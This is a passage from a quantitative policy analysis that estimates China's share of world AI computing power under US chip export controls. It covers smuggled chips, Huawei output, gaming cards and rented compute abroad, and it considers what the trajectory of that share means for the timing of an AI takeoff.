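| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
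| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's estimates are higher mainly because it assumed faster chips. It assumed that Blackwell chips, such as the B200, made up about half of the 2025 trade, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its market calculation. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to one large case announced by prosecutors.

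Trade statistics offer a rough independent check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest alleged smuggling case that Epoch AI covers, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap in the trade data would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the median estimate for all smuggling. Trade records can differ for reasons other than smuggling, and some of these servers may not have been for AI.

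There seems to be no comparable estimate of smuggling for 2026. Legal sales to China resumed on paper and US authorities disrupted several large operations, which should both reduce smuggling, but the very high price of B300 servers in China gives sellers a strong incentive to smuggle. If smuggling stays at its 2025 level, about 500,000 H100e would reach China this way in 2026. The low case is 200,000 and the high case is 1.3 million, the same range as for 2025. The high case is also close to the total if smuggling grew 2.5×, as fast as new computing power worldwide.

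The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. This supports the claim that Chinese developers use restricted chips, but it doesn't show how many they use or where the chips are, since Chinese companies could rent Blackwells abroad.

### Gaming and workstation cards

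Chinese technology companies bought more than one million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI in a single year, the Financial Times reported, according to Tom's Hardware. Most were RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s. The buyers wanted them because the cards work with Nvidia's CUDA software and because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand, which insiders put at well over five million chips.

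Like Huawei's 950PR, the RTX Pro 6000 is useful for reading prompts. Epoch AI notes that the two chips have about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth. The RTX Pro 6000's 4-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second implies about 1,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, or 0.5 H100e. One million of these cards would add 500,000 H100e.

The real total is probably lower, because the 6000D is a cut-down version for China and the RTX Pro 5000 is a smaller card. If the million cards average 0.2 to 0.3 H100e each, which is a guess, they add 200,000 to 300,000 H100e.

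The Financial Times report may also explain why IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, even though hardly any licensed H200s had arrived. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier. IDC did not name the models or state whether its count included smuggled chips. The 678,000 would amount to about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s, 340,000 if all were as fast as the RTX Pro 6000, and 1.5 million if all were B300s.

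They seem most likely to be mainly workstation cards, because Beijing had restricted H20 imports. Also, if they were mainly B300s, more computing power would have been smuggled in six months than Epoch AI's median estimate for all years through 2025. Adding IDC's Nvidia count to the other estimates would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

### The flow share for 2026

Nvidia accounts for most of the world total. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100e. Google's own accelerators, supplied by Broadcom, are the next largest source. Broadcom shipped two million H100e of them in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. If the first quarter matched the second and the fourth matches the third, Google's chips add six million H100e over the year. AMD and Amazon probably add two or three million between them, and Huawei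 about 0.9 million, for a total of 32–33 million.

Extrapolating from recent growth gives the same result. Chipmakers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of them from Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If quarterly sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, 2026 sales would total 33 million H100e.

The 23 million H100e figure is uncertain mainly because it depends on large shipments of Nvidia's new Rubin chips late in the year. If all 5.9 million chips were B300s, they would come to only about 13 million H100e. If Nvidia reached only 18 million H100e, the world total would be about 28 million.

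The table compares the sum of China's sources with a world total of 33 million, plus the graphics cards and smaller Chinese makers' chips that this total leaves out.

| Source, in H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 670,000 | 880,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 150,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
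| Gaming and workstation cards | 200,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 1,250,000 | 2,030,000 | 3,700,000 |
| Flow share | 4% | 6% | 11% |

The sources are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at once. If the errors are independent, and the world total could be off by 15%, the range narrows to about 5–9%. If Beijing releases the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong before the end of the year, the central estimate would rise from 6% to about 8%. With McGuire's three million H200s, the estimate would have been about 15%.

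A flow share of 6% is twice the 3% in the worked example, so China's stock share would level off higher than the example country's. But the flow share has been falling. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e. Together with 480,000 smuggled H100e and the H20s that arrived before the April ban, that gave China at least 8% of the roughly 13 million H100e added worldwide that year. The same three sources (Huawei, smuggling and legal Nvidia sales) come to just over 4% in 2026, or 6.5% even if smuggling had grown 2.5×.

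China's chip supply looks much stronger by number of chips than by computing power. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei made 18% as many accelerators as Nvidia sold in 2025 and should reach about 25% in 2026. But its chips will provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia's do, because the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast. One smuggled B300 is as fast as 15 average Alibaba chips at 8-bit calculations.

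Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. IDC gives Nvidia 34% of the market by number of chips in the first half of 2026, which The Standard presented as a loss of ground to domestic rivals. In the central estimate, Nvidia hardware still provided about 42% of the computing power that China added over the year, mostly without licences. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power on paper. However, the central estimate is 880,000 H100e from Huawei and 850,000 from Nvidia, so a modest error in the smuggling figure could reverse their order.

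### The outlook to 2030

After 2026, when Huawei's stored foreign HBM should have run out, the flow share depends heavily on memory supply. In a scenario where Huawei uses only HBM made in China, Epoch AI projects that it would produce just under one million H100e in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's throughout 2026–2028.

This projection already assumes rapid growth in Chinese memory production. CXMT, the main Chinese maker, would raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73× in 2026 to 11× in 2028. But Nvidia's newer chips would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7×. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly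 200× in 2026 and 100× in 2028.

The gap narrows faster in memory bandwidth, from 71× to 32×. By that measure, Chinese supply would equal about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1%.

The 1% projection covers only Huawei's chips with HBM. It leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. Huawei's published plans don't include more of these, but it has already built one and could presumably build another if memory stays scarce. The projection also leaves out other Chinese designers. Huawei would get 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, and if the others used the rest equally well, total Chinese output would be about 50% higher than projected for Huawei alone.

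Epoch AI also estimated that if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled foreign HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it could produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Its most optimistic case for Chinese production in 2030 assumes that China processes two million memory wafers a month, compared with the 1.4 million in some estimates, and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e in a year.

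| Case | Year | Huawei's output (H100e) | Relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| With ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | 11 million | about 11% |
| Rapid expansion of Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The last row overstates Huawei's relative position, because Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after 2028. If Nvidia still makes about 70% of the world's new computing power in 2028, world output that year will be roughly 140 million H100e. Huawei's 2030 output would then be 8–13% of the world total if other makers' output stayed flat after 2028, and 4–6% if it doubled by 2030.

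In December 2025, McGuire's middle case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, and his "very aggressive" case had 800,000 and two million. Epoch AI's later estimates are 800,000 and 1.5 million, well above his middle case. His conclusion about computing power held up better. In the aggressive case, Huawei produced 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is just under 4%.

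The better arguments for optimism about Huawei concern how well its chips work together. It plans to link up to 8,192 of them in one system in late 2026, while Nvidia's Blackwell racks link 72. Software could also improve as more Chinese developers work on Huawei's hardware. These gains would raise the useful work per chip in ways that H100e doesn't capture. But Huawei can't connect thousands of chips to one another at full speed, and Epoch AI found too little evidence from real workloads to tell how much of the gap with Nvidia the larger systems close.

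Huawei's main plan for much faster chips is to stack logic dies vertically, but its accelerators won't use this until 2030. Until then, China's flow share can be well above 2% only with smuggled chips or memory, foreign graphics cards, or many more chips without HBM.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent accelerators in data centres outside China. Renting adds to the compute they can use but not to what China owns, because the provider keeps the chips when the contract ends and a foreign government can cut off access before then. Rented compute therefore belongs in neither the flow share nor China's compute stock.

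ChinaTalk estimates the rented total at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It simulated the capacity of known projects, especially in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. Even the low end is more than the 460,000 H100e that it estimates China has bought legally from foreign makers since 2020.

King's range is much wider, from 670,000 to nine million H100e. The low figure comes from deals that journalists have reported. For the high figure, she started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million, removing the chips that American AI developers use left 11 million, and removing smaller buyers that aren't cloud companies left nine million. This is the total that anyone could have rented, so it is an upper limit on what Chinese companies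 rented, and King thinks the true number is probably near the low end.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This objection seems weak because most training traffic passes between chips in the same building, so a developer in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and wait for the result. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one of the newsletter's readers pointed out.

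On 16 November 2026 the US government issued an interim rule against this kind of remote use. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported. The Straits Times describes the rule as a limit on chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely. If so, it applies to new sales, as the earlier controls did, and Chinese customers might keep using capacity that is already running, but only until their contracts end.

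The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 for a B300, that would buy 2.5–3.5 million H100e, more than the central estimate of two million from all of China's own sources in 2026. China would have rented fewer than that, because some of the money would have been spent on networking equipment and some of the chips would have served customers elsewhere.

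Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If that is right, the rule will not slow the growth of world computing power, and the share that China owns will shrink as fast as before.

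## What the estimates of China's compute share show

Published estimates of China's share of world computing power range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. On a common basis, China owned about two million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% of the world total. Its share was probably around 15% when the controls began in 2022, and it stayed near that level until the United States banned the H800 in late 2023. By the end of 2026 it will probably be 6–8%.

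### The published estimates

The 15% figure comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who collected public records of about 500 large AI computing systems, covering 10–20% of world capacity. Systems in China provided about 20% of the sample's total performance in 2019, 40% at the start of 2022 and 15% in March 2025. They were unsure whether the 2022 peak was real, since a single system can shift the shares in such a small sample. One Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, has over 100,000 processors that may not qualify as AI chips.

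The 15% is based on 16-bit arithmetic. The same sample includes 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. China has 11% of that total, and including other countries would lower its share further. Some of the Chinese systems apparently use chips that gain little speed from 8-bit numbers.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimate includes all of Huawei's Ascend chips, the Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, and 10–20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the October 2022 controls. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI lists under a separate owner.

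Six months later, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 was in China, counting chips made there, and 72% was in the United States.

ChinaTalk arrived at 2.8 million H100e both by adding up chips from every source and by estimating how many chips China's AI workloads require. The first total includes about one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

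| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Large systems located in China | 15% (at most 11% in H100e) |
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Chips bought openly by Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, imports | October 2026 | Chips in China, sold since 2022 | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk, supply | About end of 2025 | Chips from all sources, plus rented ones | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) |
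| ChinaTalk, demand | About end of 2025 | Chips needed for China's workloads | 2.8 million H100e (1.9–5.6 million) |

### Why the estimates differ

Adding the missing categories closes most of the gap. The table below adds them one at a time, starting with the chips that China bought openly, and uses a world total of 20 million H100e. Smuggled chips don't change that total, because Nvidia had already sold them to someone else. Chips from the smaller Chinese makers raise it by about 1%.

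| Category | H100e added | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sales by Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 1,170,000 | 1.17 million | 6% |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 640,000 | 1.81 million | 9% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 200,000 | 2.02 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 3.04 million | 15% |

The share in the first row is slightly higher than Epoch AI's published share, partly because ChinaTalk counts 441,000 H100e of lawful Nvidia sales, while Epoch AI counts 400,000. ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million rather than 3.04 million because it uses a lower estimate of smuggling. Excluding rented chips, which belong to someone else, China's compute stock comes to 2.02 million, close to the two million used in earlier calculations.

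Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips by the nationality of the company that owns them, wherever its data centres are, while the customs estimate assigns them by the country they are in. The customs estimate therefore includes chips at a foreign company's site in China but excludes those at a Chinese company's site in Malaysia. Few foreign companies are likely to run large AI data centres in China, so this difference probably matters less than smuggling.

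The sales counts also include failed and uninstalled chips. Epoch AI records a sale when the chip reaches its first buyer, which may be a company that assembles servers. A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, gives a rough check. It put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, the usual unit for such statistics, it equals 1.6 million H100s, or four fifths of the 2.02 million. The rest could be uninstalled chips, failed chips, or smuggled chips that owners did not report. With 12–16 million H100e running worldwide then, China's share of working compute would have been 10–13%.

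Measuring compute by peak speed can overstate or understate China's share. If Huawei's chips achieved half as much of their rated speed in practice as Nvidia's do, China's share would fall from 10% to about 8%. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e but have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. Counting the H20s by bandwidth and all other chips by arithmetic speed would raise China's share to about 16%.

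A national share also doesn't measure how many chips work together in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How much the demand-side estimate adds

The two ChinaTalk totals agree almost exactly, and their authors did not share their work until they had finished. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the demand-side total depends on a guess about how many Chinese chips are idle.

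On the demand side, ChinaTalk estimated that answering users' requests keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, which requires 431,000 if chips in service work 55% of the time. It estimated that training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year, based on the hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3, raised by half for likely underreporting. That requires another 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation. Dividing the total of about 558,000 by an assumed 20% utilisation of the whole fleet gives 2.8 million H100e.

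ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e already includes idle time. Training occupies about 34,000 H100e when averaged over the year, so only about 271,000 are busy at an average moment, or 10% of the published total of 2.8 million. Dividing 271,000 by 20% would give 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. The choice between 10% and 20% rests mostly on conversations with people in the industry, so the demand-side figure can't confirm the number of chips to within a factor of two.

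ChinaTalk's projections for 2026 raise a similar doubt. If inference demand grew fivefold, as worldwide use of AI models recently has, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year under the same method, but it is projected to own about four million. Either demand will grow much more slowly, or companies will make much more use of chips they already have.

### A yearly series

Sales data can provide a series that covers the whole period. Given a world stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the growth rates given earlier imply about 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2023.

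A calculation from Nvidia's revenue gives nearly the same result. You et al. list $38.9 billion of revenue from AI computing hardware and related services in the year to January 2024, and an average H100 price of about $30,700. Dividing the revenue by the price gives 1.27 million H100e. If ChinaTalk's count of China's A100s was 15% of all A100s, the world stock in October 2022 was about 420,000 H100e. Together, these come to about 1.7 million H100e.

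The series' figures for China combine ChinaTalk's count of lawful purchases with Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and smuggling. They leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers because there is no reliable yearly breakdown of their sales. The 2026 row uses the central estimates for Huawei, licensed H200s and smuggling from the account of new arrivals.

| Date | World stock (H100e) | China's stock | Share | Share without smuggled chips |
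|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 0.42 million | 62,000 | 15% | 15% |
| October 2023 | 1.35 million | 217,000 | 16% | 16% |
| December 2023 | 1.7 million | 217,000 | 13% | 13% |
| December 2024 | 6.7 million | 720,000 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| December 2025 | 20 million | 1.81 million | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| December 2026 (projected) | 53 million | 3.24 million | 6.1% | 4.0% |

Adding the smaller Chinese makers and the graphics cards that companies use for AI would raise the 2026 share to about 7.5%.

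### When the share fell fastest

China's share of total computing power rose slightly in the year after the first controls of October 2022. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s equal to about 17% of the computing power added worldwide that year, enough to raise their share, as the share equation predicts.

The steepest fall came at the end of 2023, after the H800 ban ended sales of that chip to China. China's share went from 16% to 13% in about two months, a pace of 20 percentage points a year. The timing fits an abrupt end to sales, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the series includes no smuggled or Chinese-made chips for 2023. Chips delivered just before the ban may also have gone into service months later, in which case China's share of working compute fell later and more gradually.

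The calendar year in which China's share fell most depends on whether smuggled chips are counted. Without them, the largest fall was 4.4 percentage points in 2024. With them, the share fell by only about two points in 2024 and 1.6 points in 2025, and the largest annual fall is the three points projected for 2026. Smuggling therefore spread the effect of the 2023 ban over several years.

Stored memory also slowed the decline in China's share, though it did not pause it, as a large store of components can. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers that Epoch AI could not identify took about 38% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, according to its *FAQ*. This fits reports of Chinese stockpiling before the December rule. The memory reached China's compute stock a year later, inside Huawei's chips. Huawei's 910Cs added about 460,000 H100e in 2025, and without them China's share at the end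 of that year would have been about 7% instead of 9%. The share is projected to fall faster in 2026 as the stored memory runs out.

The halt in H20 sales in April 2025 is barely visible in the estimates of China's compute share. If Nvidia had kept selling a million H20s a year, as it did in 2024, China would have received about 76,000 more H100e by December, or 0.4 percentage points of world compute. If sales had grown 2.5× instead, the difference would have been 1.5 percentage points.

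Smuggled chips also replaced some of the H20s China did not receive. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth entered China in the three months after the ban, which Epoch AI estimates at about 44,000 H100e. Three months of H20 sales at the 2024 rate would have supplied about 37,000. The halt reduced China's inference capacity much more, since the half-million H20s it did not receive would have had the memory bandwidth of 600,000 H100s.

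### Dilution, new chips and retirements

In yearly steps, with w as the old world stock divided by the new one, the share equation becomes:

new share = w × old share + (1 − w) × flow share

In 2025, for instance, w was 6.7/20, or about one third, so China's existing chips fell from 10.7% of the world's compute to 3.6%. New chips added 5.5 points.

| Period | Points lost to dilution | Points added by new chips | Flow share | Share at the end |
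|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 – October 2023 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 17% | 16.1% |
| November – December 2023 | 3.3 | 0 | 0% | 12.8% |
| 2024 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 10% | 10.7% |
| 2025 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 8% | 9.1% |
| 2026 (projected) | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4% | 6.1% |

Growth in the world's compute took several percentage points off China's share in every full year, including the year before the H800 ban, when China got enough new chips to keep its share from falling. The share began to fall only when China stopped getting enough new chips to offset this dilution. By the end of 2025, the chips China had owned in October 2022 made up 0.3% of the world's compute.

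Chip retirements can't explain a measurable part of the decline in China's share. Even if every A100 that China bought before the first controls had stopped working by the end of 2025, China's share would have been only 0.3 percentage points lower. The extra yearly loss estimated for restricted chips lowers it by about 0.1 points. No published count is accurate enough to detect either difference, so these estimates can't show whether China's chips last longer or fail sooner than other countries'.

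The series adds up deliveries without subtracting losses, so its shares follow the equation by construction and can't be used to test it. They can be used to test the simpler version, in which the flow share drops once and then stays constant. A constant flow share of 8.8% from the end of 2023 would give the right compute share for the end of 2025, but it would give 9.8% for the end of 2024, about a point too low, and 8.9% for the end of 2026, almost three points above the projection. The country in the worked example is an even worse guide to China, since its share was down to 3.6% after three years, when China still had about 9%. A forecast of China's share has to start from a flow share that declines each year, and the 2026 flow share of 4% comes mostly from estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggling.

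A stronger check compares the series with counts made by other methods. Interpolating the series gives China a share of about 10% in March 2025, and the sample of AI supercomputers gives at most 11% in H100e. The sample covers roughly the same fraction of China's estimated stock as of the world's, about an eighth, so there is no sign that it misses Chinese systems more often than others. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more cautious and treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers as lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

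The customs estimate of 10% also fits the sales data. If the customs data run to the middle of 2026, the corresponding estimate from sales is about 9%, counting the smaller Chinese makers and graphics cards. The two methods are not fully independent, since both rely on estimates of how many chips Chinese companies make.

### How large the errors could be

How much China's share of compute fell under the export controls depends heavily on how many chips were smuggled, which is uncertain. China's share at the end of 2025 was about 7% using Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips and about 14% using its high estimate, which is hardly below the share when the controls began. If the high estimate is right, the controls changed where China got its chips, from open sales to smuggling, much more than they changed its share.

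The starting share of 15% in October 2022 is also uncertain, because it is the middle of an assumed range and not a measurement. China's share was almost the same three years later if Chinese companies bought 10% of the A100s, but fell by more than half if they bought 20%. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, which supports the upper part of the range. However, the 2022 total leaves out Google's own accelerators, and including them would lower China's share.

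Shipment data suggest that the series misses some Nvidia hardware. IDC's figures imply that about 1.2 million Nvidia accelerators were shipped in China in the first half of 2025. Even over the full year, H20 deliveries and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips total fewer than 800,000. If the remaining cards averaged 0.2 to 0.5 H100e, like the workstation cards that Chinese companies buy for AI, they would add 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points to China's share.

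Market shares within China depend on which chips analysts include, so they don't settle the matter. Chinese makers took nearly 41% of the country's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to IDC data in Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes As Domestic Chipmakers Enjoy Bigger Share* (2026). TrendForce (2026) expected them to take nearly 90% of the market for high-end chips in 2026. That forecast is plausible only if it leaves out smuggled chips and graphics cards.

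## What the delay means for the timing of an AI takeoff

China will probably start 2027 with 6–8% of the world's computing power, and its share will keep falling as long as it gets a smaller share of new chips than it has of existing computing power. A chip control's effect on a takeoff depends on how far China's share has fallen when the takeoff begins. To have even half its effect by a takeoff in mid-2028, a control must be cutting deliveries by autumn 2027. If the takeoff is decades away, chips from the 2020s will hardly matter, and China's share will depend on how many chips its own factories can make by then.

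### Counting from the fall in deliveries

If a country's flow share drops once and stays down, the fraction of the effect that has arrived after T years is

1 − e^(−kT)

At the turnover rate of 1.02 from the worked example, this share is 40% after six months, 50% after about eight months, 64% after a year and 90% after 2.3 years.

An export control starts to take effect when chip deliveries fall, which can be a year or more after the US government announces the rule, as happened with the H800 sales and Huawei's stored memory. Loosening a control takes time too. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that seven months after President Trump announced the H200 sales, the US was licensing more buyers but deliveries remained negligible.

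Suppose a takeoff begins in the middle of 2028. For 90% of a control's effect to arrive by then, deliveries would have had to fall by about the end of March 2026. For half of the effect to arrive, they would have to fall by late October 2027. If Washington issued a rule at the start of 2027 and it took a year to reduce deliveries, as in 2022, only 40% of its effect would arrive before the takeoff began.

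### Three dates for a takeoff

Anthropic wrote in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that it expects transformative AI by 2028. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027, also put the crucial period in 2027–2028. *Why America Wins*, by the same forecasters at the AI Futures Project, adds that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s instead. The takeoff dates used here are mid-2028, the early 2030s and, as an arbitrary example of a distant takeoff, 2045.

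The comparison assumes that China starts 2027 with 7% of world compute and then gets 3% of new installations. It also assumes that world installations grow 2.5× in 2027 and 1.7× a year after that. The slower growth after 2027 is based on *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, in which Dean (2025) expected limits on wafer supply to slow growth in chip output to about 1.25× a year, while chips improved by 1.35× a year. Multiplying the two gives 1.7×. On these assumptions, the world adds about 140 million H100e in 2028, the same as the total implied by Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia.

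The date when Chinese production recovers is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, only after 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts China's own estimate for catching up in chip production at ten years. The table therefore shows two possible recoveries. In the first, China's flow share rises by three percentage points a year from 2030 until it reaches 20%, the low end of China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the second, the same rise starts in 2035.

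| Takeoff begins | China's share, recovery from 2030 | China's share, recovery from 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Start of 2030 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Start of 2032 | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Start of 2035 | 14% | 3.0% |
| Start of 2045 | 20% | 20% |

China's share of world compute is lowest after its old chips have become a tiny part of the world total and before its chip factories have recovered. If the recovery is late, a takeoff in the early 2030s would come at that low point, when China's share would be smaller than in 2028. If the recovery starts in 2030, the low point comes just before then, and by 2032 China is already better placed than in 2028. In both cases, the chips China owned at the end of 2026 make up only 0.2% of world compute by 2032. By 2045, the controls of the 2020s could matter only through their effect on China's chip industry.

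The 3% flow share may be too high for the late 2020s. It would require China to get about 2.5 million H100e in 2027 and 4.2 million in 2028, compared with about two million in 2026, even though its stock of foreign memory is running out. If China gets only 1.5% of new installations, its share in mid-2028 and at the start of 2030 is roughly one percentage point lower.

A takeoff might also need a minimum amount of computing power, whatever a country's share of the world total. In mid-2028 China would have about eight million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of 2024. But McGuire estimated that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2× a year since 2018. At that pace, such a run would need 8.6 times as much in mid-2028 as at the end of 2026, while China's stock would only double, so the run would take up about four times as much of China's capacity. According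 to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and experts think a leading run could need millions by 2030.

### What a small share costs when AI does the research

Once AI systems can do AI research, the supply of researchers grows far faster than the number of chips for testing their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI made the pool of research talent 1,000 times larger, with all of them as good as the best human researchers. Progress sped up by only 25×, because there was too little computing power for all the experiments.

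This figure gives a rough idea of how much a compute disadvantage slows progress. If doubling both talent and compute doubles the speed of progress, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times the talent implies that the speed of progress grows with roughly the square root of each. A project with a quarter of its rival's compute but as many equally good AI researchers would then progress about half as fast. If it could also run only a quarter as many AI researchers, it would progress a quarter as fast.

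In mid-2028, China's combined compute could plausibly be about a quarter of the leading American company's. The AI Futures Project expected that company to have 15–20% of world compute and China to have 15%. It thought China could come close to the company by putting 10 of its 15 percentage points into a single national project while American compute stayed divided. But if China has only about 4% of world compute, merging all of it would give China less than a third of the leading American company's compute.

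So far, however, compute has been a poor guide to the quality of a country's models. China's stock of compute at the end of 2026 is about what the United States had in October 2024, a lag of about two years. This assumes that the US held 72% of the world total then, which has been its share of sales since 2022. But in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in models at several months or more. It attributed China's success in keeping up to talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project pointed to how easily new methods leak between companies.

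Much depends on whether those leaks would continue in a takeoff. Dean expected the leading company to delay releases of its best models in 2027 and use them internally. Competitors could then learn less from them, and China's lack of chips would matter more than it does now. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that American strength lies in total compute, even when Chinese models score as well on tests. The country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model.

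### How a takeoff changes the turnover rate

If AI companies respond to a takeoff with a construction surge, old chips' share of total compute shrinks faster. At 4× growth a year, the turnover rate is about 1.5 a year, and the share held in grandfathered chips halves in less than six months instead of eight months. But chip factories take years to build, and Dean expected AI-designed chips to make little difference by the end of 2027, partly because companies would use most of their automated research for other things.

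A short takeoff would barely change countries' shares of the world's compute. If China entered it with 4.1% and kept getting 3% of new installations, its share would still be about 3.7% after six months at the recent turnover rate. A late change in export controls would have time to matter only if the takeoff lasted for years.

Limits on wafer supply would make old stock count for longer. If installations grew 1.7× a year, the turnover rate would settle at about 0.62 a year, including the 10% yearly loss. A grandfathered share would then halve in 13 months, and a control would take 3.7 years to reach 90% of its effect.

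A shortage of electricity could slow the change further. If data centres got no more power, the world's computing power could grow only as owners replaced old chips with more efficient ones. By Dean's figures, computing power per watt rises about 1.8× between the chips most used in 2023–24 and those he expected for 2027–28, or 16% a year. A country that got no new chips and lost 3% of its old ones a year would then lose half its share of the world's computing power in about four years.

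Power probably won't be the main limit in 2028. Dean expected AI data centres to need 60 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2027, including 50 gigawatts in the United States, around 3.5% of American generating capacity. The AI Futures Project agreed, but counted China's energy supply as another reason a takeoff in the 2030s would suit China better.

The most extreme slowdown would come from a war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Almost no new chips would be installed, so each country's share would stay roughly the same, though China's would rise if its own factories kept running. The chips a country already owned would then matter far more than in any of the cases in the table.

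### Moving chips from users to research

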